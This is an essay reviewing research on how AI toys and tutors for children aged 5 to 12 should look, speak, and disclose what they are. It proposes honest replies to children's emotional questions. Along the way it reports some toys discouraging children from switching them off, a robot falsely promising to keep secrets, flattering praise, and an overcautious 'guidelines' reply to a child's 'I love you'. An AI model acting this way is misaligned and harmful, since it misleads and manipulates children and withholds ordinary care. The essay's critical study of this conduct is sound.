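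In some of their ratings, children may partly have been repeating the descriptions they heard. A child who has just heard that the feeling robot can't understand things with its mind will naturally call it less smart. The experimenter had also called that robot "nice" when introducing it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi found that the niceness ratings didn't depend on how soon the question followed the description. That is only partly reassuring, because every child had heard the word. The naming task is better evidence, since the descriptions didn't mention who knew the names of objects.

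The robot with no abilities still averaged 1.56 for niceness, about the middle of the scale. Children may have liked Nao's rounded face and body, or they may have been polite about a robot that had done nothing wrong.

For a product, the equivalent of these descriptions is the text on the box or how the toy introduces itself. A company that writes "Bruno loves learning with you" is adding a human-like feature, even if it doesn't change the toy's voice or fur. This experiment gives little reason to claim that a maths tutor has emotions, because telling children that a robot could think made them keener to learn from it than telling them it could feel.

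### Names, "I", timing and movement

In *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot*, Martin, MacIntyre and colleagues (2020) varied several features of a robot at once in a study of 82 three-year-olds. Some children met a Nao robot that called itself Kira, seemed to move by itself and said its favourite food was ice cream. Others met the same model, but it had an ID number instead of a name, acted only when someone pressed a button and said it got its energy from the wall. Each version spoke in either a friendly or a monotone voice.

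When the robot dropped a xylophone stick and reached for it, neither the package of features nor the voice affected whether children helped. These features didn't affect how alive the children thought the robot was, either. Three-year-olds help almost anyone, though, so a 7-year-old might respond differently. The name, stated preferences and movement also changed together, so the experiment can't show the effect of the name alone.

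Both versions of the robot said "I" and "my". A robot can use "I" while making clear that it is a machine, as in "I don't eat food", or avoid the word and still suggest an animal with an appetite, as in "Bruno adores honey". Banning "I" from a children's product would therefore do little unless the developer also checked what the product says about itself. A ban would also make some answers harder for a 5-year-old to follow, since "I didn't hear you" is clearer than "The system did not detect speech".

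Gender is difficult to leave out of a spoken tool. Children who had met Tega called it both "he" and "she", although the same actress had recorded all its lines. Children may choose a gender for a tool even if its designer doesn't specify one. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people attributed stereotyped traits and expertise to computers with male or female voices. It would be sensible to avoid giving every helper a woman's voice and every science expert a man's.

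Hanulíková and colleagues argue that children use delays and pauses to infer whether a robot has understood them. A toy that waits two seconds because of a slow internet connection might seem thoughtful or confused when it is neither. A "preparing an answer" light is a better way to explain the delay than a recorded "Hmm, let me think".

A robot's movements can attract attention without improving learning. *Robots for Foreign Language Learning* (Fischer, Niebuhr and Alm, 2021) summarises a trial with 194 children aged 5 and 6, in which a robot taught English words no better than a tablet did. The robot acted out some words with gestures, such as running, but the gestures didn't help children learn those words.

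### Does a tool have to seem human to be useful?

People who favour human-like design have a strong argument that children learn a great deal from conversation, and that a conversation needs a partner. Xu told Children and Screens that an AI reading companion, which narrated a storybook, asked questions and responded to the answers, improved children's comprehension about as much as an adult did. But the questions and feedback may have been what helped, and a tool can provide those without a human face or a life story. Xu's team also worked with PBS Kids on videos in which characters respond to a child with lines that people wrote in advance, so the characters can be responsive without generating new speech.

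Engagement is a fairly weak argument for making the tool human-like. In the study by Kory Westlund and colleagues, children's faces showed more engagement with the expressive voice, but a lively delivery is only one part of seeming human. Holding a child's attention for longer is also only useful if the child is doing something worthwhile.

In several of Xu's studies, children put less effort into answering an AI than into answering a person, particularly in back-and-forth discussions. Xu suggests that this may be because current systems lack some of a person's tone, responsiveness and facial expression, and because children know that no person is listening. Better voices and faces could help with the first problem, but they would help with the second only if they made the child forget that the tool was an AI. Xu adds that children may feel safer sharing unfinished ideas with an AI because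 it doesn't judge them the way a person might. A tutor that seemed more human could lose that advantage.

Children are also used to talking animals and toys from books and television, so a talking bear probably won't bewilder them. But a bear in a book says the same thing to every reader, and experience with storybooks may not prepare a child for Bruno, which uses the child's name and answers questions no author anticipated.

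### What could go wrong

Critics worry that a human-like tool will lead children to expect human abilities. Hanulíková and colleagues describe a "habitability gap", a mismatch between how human a robot sounds and how well it can hold a conversation. A child who hears a warm, fluent voice may assume that the toy remembers yesterday's game or can see the drawing in front of it. Better language models have narrowed the gap but haven't closed it, since a toy with no camera still can't see the drawing.

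The evidence is mixed on whether more human-like tools make children more likely to misplace their trust. Hanulíková and colleagues cite work by Romeo and others as showing that children comply more with requests from a more human-sounding robot. But the 4-to-6-year-olds in Haber and colleagues' study preferred a familiar voice assistant to a teacher. Children can trust a plain plastic speaker a great deal, so making a tool look less human won't be enough to calibrate their trust.

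The concern that a tool blurs the line between person and machine is harder to assess, because critics can mean two things by it. They may mean that a child won't know whether a person or a machine is speaking, or that a child who knows it is a machine will still treat it as having a mind. Making the tool an animal character can prevent the first problem without preventing the second, because a child may treat the character as having a mind even though it is clearly not a person.

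### Does an animal character avoid the problem?

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, had 23 children aged 5 and 6 tell stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The children also told stories with a parent, and then with the parent and Fluffo together. Fluffo had moving facial expressions, called the children by name and was presented as living in the nearby mountains.

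Fluffo's face is clearly not human, but the children still thought it had many mental abilities. On average, they said yes to 4.4 out of 5 questions about whether it could know, understand or learn things, 4.0 about senses such as seeing and hearing, and 3.6 about emotions. They gave their own parents scores between 4.8 and 5 in these areas. A researcher checked each of Fluffo's replies before the software spoke it, so the conversation must have been slower than one between people, but the children still gave Fluffo high scores.

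Fluffo is a fictional character, so a child who says that Fluffo can be happy may just mean that it's true in the story, like Winnie-the-Pooh's love of honey. Five-year-olds also tend to answer yes to yes/no questions. Kim and colleagues didn't compare Fluffo with a plainer version, so the study can't show whether or how the panda's face affected the scores.

Children who attributed more mind to Fluffo didn't take more turns in the conversation. There were too few children to rule out a moderate link, but the result doesn't support the idea that a tool must seem to have a mind to keep a 5-year-old talking.

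Kim and colleagues also measured brain activity. Children with more activity in a region linked to thinking about minds, while alone with Fluffo, tended to report feeling more scared at the end. The paper connects this to the "uncanny valley", the idea that nearly human things can be unsettling. But the test was exploratory and included only 18 children, and the average rating for feeling scared was only 1.27 on a scale that went up to 4, so the result is weak support for that explanation and not a good reason to avoid cartoon pandas.

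An animal form therefore makes a child very unlikely to think a human being is on the other end, as long as the child can see the animal, but it doesn't stop the child from thinking that the character sees, knows or feels. A robot character has the advantage of looking like what it is, but a robot can also have a face, a name and a favourite food, as Nao does.

The back story is probably easier to fix than the character's appearance. Fluffo could look the same without living in the mountains and, if asked about its favourite food, could say that it is a computer character and doesn't eat. An inexpensive experiment could test the effects of the panda and the back story separately by giving the same replies to four groups of children, who would get both, only one or neither. The results would help settle the disagreement among the Digital Wellness Lab's experts about friendly non-human characters.

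### Will children still be able to hear the difference?

Grindal, the president of SRI Education, argues in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine* that preschoolers can tell AI from people largely because it still pauses too long, speaks slightly too fast, sounds mechanical or talks like an adult reading a script. He calls these problems fixable and predicts that once developers fix them, young children won't reliably know the difference and will bond with the machine as a feeling, trustworthy friend.

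In short recordings, AI voices have largely stopped sounding mechanical. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 6 of the 8 AI clips were judged human by most listeners, and 5 of the 8 human clips were judged AI, so the majority was right about at most 5 of the 16. Listeners treated hesitations and imperfections as signs of a real person, but AI voices can have those too. Training may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their judgements.

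Live conversation is harder for AI to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that take in speech and reply in speech, and none passed as human. People judged real human conversations to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, and they judged the AI systems to be human significantly less often. These results date from February 2026, and voice models have probably improved since then.

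None of this shows how well a 6-year-old would do with a current voice model. The closest evidence concerns text and pictures. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked 37 children aged 6 to 10 whether each item came from a "SmartBot" or from a teacher, Ms. Shelby. The children were right 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and tended to say that items came from the human. Adults were right 59% of the time. Children did worst with faces, at 43%, and their accuracy didn't improve with age. The items came from older image and text generators, so items from newer generators would probably be at least as hard to spot.

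The first half of Grindal's prediction therefore looks likely to come true, if it hasn't already, but the second half doesn't necessarily follow. Children can know what an AI is without being able to detect one. In the study by Langer and colleagues, children couldn't recognise the SmartBot's work, but about 95% said it wasn't alive and only about a fifth said it had feelings. What children believe about a speaker can also affect them even when they can't tell from its sound what it is, as in the treasure-hunt game by Gampe and colleagues.

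Teaching children to recognize AI by its robotic voice would be a mistake, because that sign is already unreliable and will become more so. It could also do harm if a child concludes that a voice that says "um" must belong to a person. Designers can instead include a deliberate cue, such as a clearly artificial voice or a body that is plainly a toy's. Such a cue will remain unless the company removes it, while an accidental flaw could disappear with the next update. The cue can't tell the child everything about the tool, so it should support a clear statement, not replace one.

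### Choosing each feature separately

In this table, "not isolated" means that none of the experiments above changed that feature alone and measured its effect on children.

| Feature | State of the evidence | Reasonable choice for now |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive delivery | Supported for stories at ages 4–7, by one small study | Use a lively voice for stories |
| Human-sounding timbre | Contested | Prefer an openly artificial voice if children can understand it easily |
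| Human face or body | Contested; a visible person changes how children respond, but a robot taught words no better than a tablet | Leave it out unless the task needs it |
| Animal or robot character | Contested; children still attribute a mind to it | Allow it, without a made-up life |
| Name | Not isolated | Use one if it helps children know what to call the tool |
| Gender | Not isolated | Avoid matching voices to stereotyped roles |
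| Use of "I" | Not isolated | Allow it in true sentences |
| Speed of replies | Not isolated | Reply promptly and show when the tool is working |
| Movement | Gestures didn't help word learning at ages 5–6; other effects not isolated | Move only to show something useful |

The case for an openly artificial voice rests partly on which mistake would do more harm. Using an artificial voice unnecessarily would lose a little warmth, but if a human-sounding voice misleads children, it will most affect those too young to read a label saying the tool is an AI. Someone who thinks warmth matters a great deal in getting a shy 5-year-old to speak could reasonably choose the human-sounding voice, and it would be worth comparing the two voices with shy children.

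Most of these experiments involved children under 10, so they offer little guidance on 11- and 12-year-olds. Children that age can usually read the answers, so a homework tool for them can work well as text alone, without a face, a voice or made-up personal tastes.

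## Should the tool act as a friend?

How a tool behaves towards a child is a separate decision from how it looks and sounds. A homework helper without a face or a voice can still tell a child that it missed them. A developer can have a tool claim feelings, call itself a friend, bring up earlier conversations, praise the child, start conversations or urge the child to stay. The developer can include any one of these behaviours without the others. For example, a character such as Bruno the bear could remember that a child's story was about a dragon without claiming that he had longed to hear the ending.

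### Eight children and three toys

Few researchers have watched primary-school children play with AI toys. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 at the University of Washington in October 2025. Over two sessions, the children played in small groups with Gabbo, Grem and Grok, three soft toys made by Curio that run on a language model. They also finished comic strips about things that might go wrong with such a toy.

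At first the children treated the toys rather like a new classmate. They asked for a name, a birthday and a favourite number, and one girl hugged a toy after it chose seven. She was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. Dangol and colleagues conclude that the children were profiling the toys as social beings. Some of the evidence for this is weak, since the researchers offered "Introduce yourself" as a prompt when play stalled, and children also ask machines about their favourite things for fun. These explanations account less well for the girl's wish for a phone number.

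The friendliness didn't last, largely because the toys responded poorly to what children said. They kept talking when children tried to interrupt, and answered a request to continue a story with "What would you like to do today?" They switched off when told "go to sleep" but not "go to bed". One child complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." After repeating themselves, shouting and shaking the toys, several children began teasing them, calling them ugly or dumb and joking about throwing one in the ocean. The toys kept responding cheerfully and often apologised.

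Dangol and colleagues argue that the children became nastier because nothing they said had consequences, and they ask whether toys should set boundaries or signal discomfort. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, because no child met a toy that objected. The toys' breakdowns may have mattered more than the lack of consequences. One child who drew Grok in the water said this was a punishment because Grok "did not work" and "did not listen". A dramatic protest could also make the teasing more fun. In earlier work by Nomura and others, children often mistreated a robot to see how it would respond.

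A toy that signals discomfort would again be claiming to have feelings. It could set the same limit without that claim by saying, "I don't play name-calling games. Shall we finish the rocket story?"

These eight children belonged to a group that regularly designs technology with researchers, so they had more practice than most children at criticizing it. Adults also sat with them throughout, and children on their own might tease less or much more.

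### Younger children and Gabbo

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study of Gabbo by Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson. They filmed 14 children aged 3 to 5 at London children's centres, mostly in disadvantaged areas, then interviewed each child and a parent. Only the oldest fall within the 5-to-12 range.

Children had constant difficulty taking turns with Gabbo. Goodacre explained in WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* (2026) that the toy's microphone wasn't listening while it spoke, so a child who answered too early in a counting game went unheard. Gabbo also mixed up parents' and children's voices, which made three-way play almost impossible. This is a serious flaw in a toy for this age. *A super-duper awesome pet* found, from play sessions and interviews with 3-to-5-year-olds, that children wanted to bring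 other people into the game.

Gabbo handled feelings badly too. When a 3-year-old said, "I'm sad," Gabbo replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), the software had misheard this as "you're sad". The reply makes sense as an answer to that sentence, so a kinder system prompt would probably not have helped, but first asking "Are you feeling sad?" might have. When a 5-year-old said, "I love you," the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Gibson told Dezeen that this looked like an overcompensating guardrail.

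Even so, most of the children liked Gabbo, and some hugged and kissed it (Restin, 2026, *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*). Goodacre stressed that this affection might only reflect a vivid imagination, but she worries that children will take their feelings to the toy instead of to a grown-up and get no comfort from either.

### The empathy gap

Cambridge researcher Nomisha Kurian argues that chatbots have an "empathy gap" (University of Cambridge, *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*). A language model learns which words tend to follow a sad message, so it can produce caring words without understanding what the person needs. Children are harder to respond to well because they often use unusual or ambiguous phrases. They are also more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as human and confide in it, so they may depend on it most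 for emotional support, where it is least reliable.

In one of Kurian's cases, from 2021, Alexa told a 10-year-old to touch a live electrical plug with a coin. Amazon then added safeguards. The case shows how unsuitable a machine's answer can be for its listener, but it fits the theory only loosely, because Alexa didn't yet run on a large language model and its answer contained no caring words. Gabbo's reply to the sad 3-year-old is a closer match, even though a hearing error caused it, because "Don't worry!" sounds kind but does nothing about the sadness.

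Models have become better at recognising distress in text since Kurian published her argument in 2024, so part of the gap she described has probably closed. The rest has less to do with what a toy says than with what a parent knows about the child and can do for her. A father who hears "nobody likes me" may remember that his daughter's best friend moved away last week. He can hug her, and on Monday he can ask the teacher how break time went.

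Kurian also points to research in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult. Such disclosures could be very useful if the robot helped the child to tell someone, but harmful if nobody else learned of them.

### Cases are not rates

The two toy studies observed 22 children in total, all using toys from one company. They show what can happen but provide very little evidence of how often it does.

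The 14 children in London were not a random sample. Even if they had been, and one of them had received a particular bad reply, the share of all children who would receive it in a similar session could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about a third. If none of them had received it, the share could still be as high as one in five. None of the 14 encountered a toy that resisted a goodbye, but staff at the US consumer group PIRG did when they tested Curio's Grok and a robot called Miko 3. Adults who deliberately look for a fault can show that it exists, but not how many children encounter it.

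Even a low rate of seriously upsetting replies could affect many children. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots, according to WIRED. If each robot has one young owner and one owner in a thousand gets such a reply, that is about 700 children. With families' consent, the companies could estimate such rates from conversation logs better than any outside researcher can.

### The case for a friendly toy

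Children loved their toys long before toys could talk. Many also have imaginary friends, and most know the friend is pretend. A child who kisses the talking toy Gabbo goodnight may be doing what earlier children did with a teddy bear. Such bonds can also help children learn. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *AI Knocking* (2024) points to research in which one-sided relationships with characters did so.

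A warm character might help most with children who find people difficult. Şahin, writing for an AI ethics institute in Munich, suggests that shy children could practise social skills with an AI and become more confident with their peers. Similarly, in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026), the surgeon Dana Suskind says that children who are anxious about reading aloud find it easier with a social robot, although they still have to learn to read in front of people.

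Critics reply that a talking toy differs from a straw bear because the child no longer makes up both halves of the conversation. Jason Yip, one of the Curio study's researchers, told UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that the toy now has an "imitation of imagination". Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, add that an AI has no needs and never requires comfort, so a child can't learn from it how to look after a friend or make up after a quarrel. Common Sense Media argues that companions that are always available and agreeable can make real relationships seem difficult by comparison.

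As it stands, that last argument would also apply to a stuffed bear, which is always available and never disagrees. Hardly anyone thinks a stuffed bear makes a child enjoy human company less. Perhaps a tool that speaks is different, but that claim needs evidence.

Optimists and critics often have the same child in mind. A lonely 7-year-old has a lot to gain from a patient partner to practise with, but also has many free hours to spend with a toy. It matters whether that child ends up spending more or less time with other children.

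### What long-term evidence exists?

There is almost no research on generative AI toys. Spichak reports that the Cambridge team found only seven earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before language models were common in toys. Kanda's two-month study of a robot in a primary school is older still. Nobody seems to have followed the same children for a year with a toy that runs on a language model. We don't know whether children's attachments to these toys deepen or fade after a few months, or how a child reacts when a company shuts down the service.

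Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 documents on children and AI and found that 5.26% explored relationships and attachment, which would fit 2 documents out of 38. The documents were policy briefs, white papers and reports, so the figure mostly reflects what organisations choose to write about, though people may misread it as a measure of this gap.

A useful study would give some families an AI toy now and others the same toy a year later. Researchers could then compare how much the children play with friends and siblings, and whom they go to when they are upset.

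Designers have to choose before those results exist. We think the current evidence favours a warm manner without claims of love or friendship. The benefits optimists hope for seem to come from patience, responsiveness and an engaging character, and a toy can have these without telling the child that it loves them. If claims of love turn out to be harmless, designers who avoided them will have lost little. People who believe that a lonely child benefits from feeling loved, even by a machine, will disagree, and no experiment has yet tested that belief.

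### "Do you love me?"

The replies below are for a child of about 6.

| Reply | "Do you love me?" | "I'm sad and nobody likes me." |
|---|---|---|
| Affectionate | "Of course! I love you so much, and I miss you when you're gone." | "I like you! I'll always be your best friend. Let's play!" |
| Cold | "I am an AI. I do not have emotions." | "I can't discuss that. Please speak to a trusted adult." |
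| Warm but truthful | "What a kind question! I'm a toy with a computer inside, and toys can't love people back. You can still hug me." | "That sounds really hard. A grown-up you trust could help. You could say, 'I had a bad day.' Who would you like to tell?" |

The affectionate answer to the first question is false, and "I miss you when you're gone" could also make the child feel guilty about going out to play. The cold answer is true, but a 6-year-old who asked hopefully may hear only a rejection. Gabbo's sentence about guidelines was worse because a young child can't tell what the problem is.

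The truthful reply in the table is close to one that Gibson suggested to Dezeen. In her version, the toy calls the child's words sweet, says it is a toy and a bot, and offers a hug. It also says, "I don't have feelings like you do". A young child could take this to mean that the toy has feelings of some other kind. "Toys can't love people back" is clearer, but it is also sadder and may be too blunt for some children. Gibson wants developers to test such replies with families, which is sensible because neither version has been studied in an experiment.

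The toy has no basis for adding "but your mum and dad love you". The child may have lost a parent, or may be asking because of something that happened at home that morning.

If an 11-year-old asks a chatbot whether it loves them, the answer needs less softening than it would for a younger child. The chatbot could say, "No, I'm software, so I can't love anyone. It's a fair thing to ask, because I can sound as if I do."

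### "I'm sad and nobody likes me"

The affectionate reply offers the toy in place of the missing friends and then changes the subject. The cold reply points the child to the right place, but it may also teach them that they aren't allowed to talk about sadness. Many adults would say, "I'm sure lots of people like you!" A toy has even less basis than they do for saying so, and the child may feel that nobody is listening.

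The truthful reply responds first to what the child said, then suggests a small next step. A 6-year-old told to "speak to a trusted adult" may not know how to begin, so the toy supplies the first words. If the child doesn't want to tell anyone yet, the toy can say that later is fine and offer a story. A distraction like this can be kind once the toy has acknowledged how the child feels.

The tool might ask an older child one question, "Did something happen today, or has it been like this for a while?", because an 11-year-old may mean one bad lunch break or six months of bullying. It should not follow this with a long interview, because the child may feel that they have told somebody when no person has heard it. A shy child might like to rehearse how to ask to join a game, which would apply Şahin's idea and encourage the child to play with other children.

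### Passing a worry to an adult

When a child is sad in an ordinary way, the tool should help them tell someone, but shouldn't tell anyone itself. If there are signs of abuse, self-harm or immediate danger, the product needs a way to alert a responsible person, and the tool should tell the child that it is doing so. That person can't always be the parent who owns the account, because the child may be afraid of that parent. The tool should also be able to suggest a teacher or a children's helpline.

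Automatic alerts can produce many false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 conversations contain a serious worry, and the software catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the others. It will send 45 correct alerts and 199 mistaken ones, so fewer than one alert in five will be right. Parents who get several false alarms may start to ignore them, and children who find that every grumble is reported to their parents may stop talking. Setting a high threshold for alerts, and often gently suggesting that the child talk to someone, would avoid many of these false alarms and unwanted reports, but would miss some children who needed help.

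Referring a child to an adult also matters in routine situations. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a toy the children called Gremmy. When its battery ran low, it told a 5-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house. A better message would have been "Ask a grown-up to charge me."

### Pretending without a false claim

The toy Gabbo often ruined make-believe, which might seem unavoidable for a toy that has to be truthful. When a 3-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present." Another time, a child tried to put it to bed and it replied that it never got tired. Both statements were true, but the children were inviting it to play, not asking what it could do.

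A pretend statement is not a lie when both players understand the game. When a child hands over an invisible box, Bruno can say, "A pretend present! I'm pulling the ribbon. What's inside?" The word "pretend" marks the game, and the question lets the child invent the contents. The question matters because a good play partner should be able to follow a child's ideas as well as offer its own, and the one long pretend game that worked with Gabbo, a rocket countdown, was the toy's idea. Goodacre wondered in comments to WIRED whether such games succeed only when the toy makes the decisions.

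The toy also has to stop pretending when the child does. If a child asks, "Are you *really* sleepy?", Bruno should answer, "No, I'm a toy, so I don't get sleepy. Shall we keep pretending?" When it's unclear whether a question is part of the game, we would have the toy answer truthfully and offer to carry on, because a short interruption does less harm than a child falsely believing that the toy loves them.

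Two limits on pretend play seem wise. Bruno can be scared of the dragon in the story, but he shouldn't pretend to have feelings about the child, because a child is most likely to want that pretence to be real. Pretend actions must also be safe if a child carries them out, so the rocket should take off from the carpet. A campaigner quoted by WIRED asks what happens when a toy says, "Let's fly out of the window?"

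### Letting the child leave

R.J. Cross of PIRG told WIRED that the Miko 3 sometimes seemed upset when she tried to turn it off, and said things like "Oh no, what if we did this other thing instead?" Schoolbag's *I used an AI toy with my child* describes a milder case. A man posing as a 4-year-old told a toy that he was tired and sleepy, and it encouraged him, asked about his day and told him jokes.

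A child should be able to end a conversation with any ordinary phrase, including "go to bed", "stop" and "I'm done". Because speech recognition can fail, the toy should also have an off switch that works immediately. Its goodbye should be short, such as "Bye!", and it shouldn't ask a question, sound sad or offer something new. The toy can also make leaving easier by saying "The end" after a story and then staying quiet.

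For the same reason, the toy shouldn't start conversations, except perhaps to give a reminder the family has set. This limit would disappoint the girl who wanted Gabbo to have a phone number, but a toy that says it is bored could interrupt a child who is drawing or playing with her brother.

### Memory and secrets

Memory is useful when it helps with the activity. A child who has spent three evenings on a dragon story will not want to explain the dragon again. The tool can remember the plot, the characters and the reading level without keeping what the child said about a quarrel at home. It can also say where a memory comes from, as in "Last time, you told me the dragon was called Pip." Young children seem to expect a device to know only what they told that device, so a toy that repeats something from the family tablet could be unsettling.

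In one of the comic strips in the Curio study, a toy forgets a girl's school friends and asks her to pay for a longer memory. The child who finished the strip had the girl haggle, asking "would I really need to pay $4.99 a month?" The researchers invented this scenario, so it isn't evidence that Curio charges for memory. It does show the uncomfortable possibility that a company could sell friendship by first presenting a toy as a friend and then charging to stop it forgetting the child.

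In another strip, a toy revealed a child's secret to the family. One child drew himself throwing the toy in the trash. Another thought the toy should apologise, and had her character stop telling it secrets. They evidently expected a toy to keep secrets, and some products encourage that expectation. When PIRG asked a Miko robot whether it would repeat what it heard, it answered, "You can trust me completely. Your secrets are safe with me." Under its privacy policies, Miko may share data with third parties.

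A toy should never promise secrecy. Bruno could say, "I can't keep secrets. A computer keeps what you tell me, and your grown-ups can read it." The wording has to match what the product does, and the toy should say it before the child confides in it.

### Praise

When a child in the Curio study told the toy, "I'm smarter than you," it agreed that he was really smart, and he called it fake. Dangol told UW News that such toys may flatter children too much.

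If Bruno calls every story amazing, a child can't tell which story was better or why. Bruno should praise less often and name something the child did: "You gave the dragon a reason to be angry." If there is nothing specific to praise, Bruno can ask what happens next.

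## How should the tool tell a child what it is?

A toy that doesn't claim to love a child still has to explain what it is. Designers use the term "disclosure" for telling users that they are dealing with an AI and what kind of thing an AI is. A child may need to know at least five separate things, and a toy can tell the truth about one while leaving out the rest.

| What the child learns | A short version | What it helps the child do |
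|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | "I'm a computer program, not a person." | Stop wondering who is on the other end |
| It has no body or family | "I don't eat, and I don't have a mum." | Treat its stories about itself as pretend |
| How it makes answers | "I learned from lots of writing how words go together." | Understand how it can sound sure and be wrong |
| Who made it and why | "A company made me and sells me." | Think about what the company wants |
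| Who can hear or read the conversation | "Your dad can read what we say." | Decide what to tell it |

A child who knows that no person is speaking may have no idea that a person can read the conversation afterwards. Companies often disclose this only in a privacy policy written for adults.

### Why "I'm an AI" explains so little

"I'm an AI" is only useful to a child who already knows roughly what an AI is. Few of the children in the first museum study by Kosoy and colleagues said they did. If the term reminds a child of a film robot that has feelings and wants to escape, the disclosure could leave the child with a more mistaken idea of the tool.

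"Robot" and "machine" are more familiar words, but they don't clarify much either, because a child can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reviews three relevant earlier studies. In one, children still felt that a robot was a companion after learning how it worked and controlling it themselves. In another, they thought a robot had feelings and free will even after seeing someone program it. In the third, children's beliefs about a robot's thoughts and emotions did not differ by whether an adult introduced it as a machine or as a friend.

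### What children learn by building one

Perhaps children need to make an AI themselves. In Druga and Ko's (2021) study, *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change when training and coding*, 52 children aged 7 to 12 spent four weeks doing this in after-school programmes in Massachusetts. They met Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo, then trained their own simple models. In one activity, they gave a computer pictures of their hands until it could play rock, paper, scissors. Before and after the course, they placed stickers to show whether they thought each machine was smart or friendly, would remember them, and so on.

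By the end, children were more likely to say that the machines would not remember them. They also seemed to find the machines less friendly, but that change did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The other answers showed no reliable change. The study had no comparison group, and snow cancelled the final round at one of the four sites.

The children became more sceptical about the machines, but it isn't clear that their new answers were more accurate. One 8-year-old pointed out that you can tell Alexa your name and ask it to remember you, and Jibo could learn to recognise faces.

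The children's explanations are more encouraging, because they began to attribute what the machines did to the people who programmed them. One 7-year-old said of Alexa, "I think they programmed her so she acts nice", which is a good start on understanding who made it and why. But an 8-year-old used similar reasoning to conclude that Jibo was "programmed to always tell the truth". Learning that people control a machine makes a child more cautious only if the child also considers that those people could be mistaken or have their own aims.

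Another building project, described in *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021), had different effects. In it, 47 pupils aged 11 to 18 programmed Alexa over five days. Their average rating of Alexa's intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0 out of 7, and they felt closer to it afterwards (3.5, up from 3.0). Their views on whether it was alive or human-like didn't change detectably. Most of the pupils were older than 12, and this study had no comparison group either. Some pupils also received a free Echo Dot speaker, which may have improved their opinion of Alexa.

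*A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019) reports that after preschoolers trained small robots, the younger children came to see robots as toys that were smarter than themselves, while the older ones saw them more as people who were less smart than themselves. So a lesson in how AI works can leave some children thinking of it as more of a person.

The lesson's content probably matters. In *What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?*, Van Brummelen, Kelleher and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier robot course in which pupils who took a module on technology's effects on society generally trusted the robot less afterwards. A child who instead builds something that works may mostly learn that the technology is impressive.

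### What changed when an adult spelled it out

Van Straten and colleagues took a more direct approach and told children which human abilities a robot lacks. They had 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 spend about 12 minutes with Nao, the small humanoid robot, which chatted, told a story, danced and played a guessing game. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she talked about things unrelated to robots, such as the dragons and wizards in fairy tales. With the other half, she talked about what Nao couldn't do. After Nao asked for a child's favourite colour, for example, she explained that robots don't have favourite things. She also turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on talking as if nothing had happened.

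| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Heard what Nao lacks | Heard about other things |
|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks, chooses and feels | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Nao is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| Nao is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| I feel close to Nao | 3.75 | 3.89 |
| I trust Nao | 3.89 | 4.33 |

The largest difference was on questions that closely matched the explanations, so some children may have been repeating what they had just heard. The researchers expected this and included a second measure of how human-like Nao seemed, worded less like the explanations. The difference on that measure was smaller but still large (2.22 against 3.53), so children's beliefs about Nao probably did change, although their sense of being with someone changed much less.

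The lower trust isn't necessarily bad. The questions were about whether Nao was honest, trustworthy and able to keep a secret, not whether its facts were right, and it is useful for a child to become less sure that a robot can keep a secret.

No product could copy this procedure, because the explanations came to 512 words, more than three minutes of talking. An interviewer questioned the children straight afterwards, so we don't know what they believed a week later. Some of the wording would be false for a current AI toy. The experimenter said that Nao couldn't respond to whatever a child thought of saying, but a toy with a language model can. "Robots can't think" is also a poor thing for a tool to say when it has just solved a child's hardest maths problem, because the child will reasonably conclude that the statement is false or that "think" is the wrong word.

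Van Straten and colleagues had an adult give the explanations, partly because a robot that explains its own lack of self-awareness seems to have some. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a later Amsterdam experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot explained itself. Children who heard that it was a machine without human mental abilities felt less close to it and trusted it less than those who didn't. A toy can avoid most of the paradox by sticking to plain facts, such as "a computer works out what I say", and not mentioning self-awareness.

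### Plain wording and friendly wording

A tool can also disclose that it is AI through its general way of talking. In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 young people aged 11 to 15 read, but did not take part in, two conversations in which a chatbot helped a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was friendly and said things like "I care" and "I've got your back". In the other, it spoke more plainly, mentioning that AI doesn't experience feelings and talking about what many students go through.

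| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Friendly | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
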